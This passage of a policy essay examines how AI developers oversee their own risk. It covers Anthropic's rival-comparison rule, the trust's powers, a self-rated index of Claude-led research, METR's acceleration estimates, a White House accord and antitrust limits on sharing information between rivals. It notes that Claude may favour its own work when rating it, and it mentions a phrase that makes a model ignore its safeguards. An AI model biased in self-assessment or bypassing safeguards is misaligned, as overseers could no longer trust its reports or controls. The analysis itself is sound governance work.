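The procedure is stricter if Anthropic believes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models make its own contribution to that risk relatively small. It must then explain how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its rivals', and the board and the trust must both approve the report. This rule is sensible because it sends the comparison to more independent people when the company has the most reason to slant it. The lead clause has no matching requirement.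 It depends on what "we" believe, and the policy doesn't specify who decides that.

The trust has some power. It can demand an outside review of a risk report, and it approves the reviewers. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), the trust would elect a majority of the board after the share offering, while the seven founders would together hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Mowshowitz reads the documents as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

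At least 200 Anthropic employees also see the full risk report, and some of them may know enough to challenge a doubtful claim about a rival. Roughly once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI has a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which may define catastrophic risk differently, so a unit inside the company would have to state in each alert which definition it was using.

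A company unit should probably report to both the chief executive and a committee of outside directors. The chief executive should get alerts first, because some dangers call for action within hours, and the committee should get the same text the same day. The committee should also approve the "significant lead" figure in advance and decide whether the head of the unit can be dismissed.

### An index that Claude rated

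In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that its model Claude leads under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. A unit inside a company would want a figure like this because it can rise months before a better model goes on sale.

Outsiders can't reproduce the index because the research records are private. Anthropic says it used its own models to rate the work, and in a 2024 study, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that language models tend to favour text they wrote themselves. Claude might credit itself with a decision that an engineer made, and readers can't tell from the published percentage whether it did.

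An outside check need not be expensive. Suppose evaluators draw 400 pieces of research at random and rate them by hand. If the true share is 26%, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.26 × 0.74 ÷ 400) ≈ 4 percentage points

That is accurate enough to confirm a rise from 1%, but not to distinguish 26% from 24%. The same raters could then apply the same definition at another developer, so that the two developers' figures could be compared.

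Other measures of automation at Anthropic differ widely. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that staff using the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. But benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The 1.9 figure matters most for the policy because Anthropic's threshold is a doubled rate of progress.

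The interval runs from well below two to well above it, so deciding whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold takes judgement. In August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the same report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, though Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned against that view. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought after reading its later assessment that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

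These people had far better evidence than any public tracker, which couldn't have seen the unreleased models behind much of the acceleration. They still disagreed, and the company was sometimes slow to notice the change. In its October filing, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

Outside readers can't settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show others how to go faster. That is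 a fair reason to keep the details from competitors, but a much weaker reason to keep them from a government unit that can hold them in confidence.

### The White House accord

Some companies will soon have to show whether they have built internal units. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump.

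Each company promised an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a board review. This is close to Schuett's arrangement, except that Schuett's auditor is internal. But the team checks the company's own models, and the accord doesn't appear to call for any comparison with a rival's.

The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding". A company that falsely claimed to have an auditor might still be breaking the law against deceiving consumers, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces.

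Some signs of implementation had appeared by early December, a few weeks before the deadline for the teams and auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators at work, but both had promised that before they signed the accord, so it is weak evidence that the accord had an effect. Better evidence would be a new team or auditor at one of the other four companies, and a published account of what the auditor is allowed to see.

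### What rivals tell one another

A company unit could avoid much guesswork if rivals told one another what capabilities they had. They already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to exchange information on weaknesses in models or their safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

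Suppose one member finds a phrase that makes its model ignore its safeguards. It can warn the others, whose models may have the same weakness, without revealing how it trains its models or when it will release the next one. A unit can use such warnings to issue alerts, but not to work out how far ahead a rival is.

Competition law makes it risky to share more, such as launch dates. An agreement to slow down together is even riskier, because it limits what customers can buy. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* notes that it is unclear whether antitrust enforcers would allow such an agreement.

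Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that the society couldn't justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. Courts are usually more tolerant of shared technical standards, so developers have a better case for agreeing on how to test a model than on when to release one.

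The law therefore makes it hard for Anthropic to get the evidence that its policy calls for. The most direct way to learn that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model is to ask, but the answer would reveal the sort of commercial plan that rivals shouldn't exchange. Developers could ask the Justice Department, which reviews proposed arrangements and says whether it intends to challenge them. They might propose that an evaluator working at several companies tell each one only whether its lead exceeds an agreed length. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. But even a yes or no would give a company information about its rivals, so the evaluator would need the department's clearance first.

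### Can the company judge its own lead?

An internal unit has the greatest advantage when the danger is in the company's own models. It can test a model during training, read the records of what an agent did and reach someone who can switch the system off. A government unit might learn of the same problem days or weeks later.

The advantage is much smaller for comparisons, because the company has full information only about itself. Comparisons also create the greatest conflict of interest. Observer reports that Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about $3.7 billion a month. It has to pay $70.7 billion for computing and other commitments in the year to September 2027, or nearly $6 billion a month. It owes this money whether or not it releases a new model, so an analyst whose estimate could delay a launch will be under pressure even if nobody says anything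 to her.

A company can reduce that pressure by paying the unit's staff in cash instead of shares and recording their estimate before executives discuss the launch. It could also give them the right to send the estimate to an outside evaluator. The company should let its own unit raise the alarm, because a false alarm would do the company little harm compared with what a missed danger could do to everyone. But if the company would use the unit's estimate to justify not pausing, someone who doesn't own its shares should have to agree.
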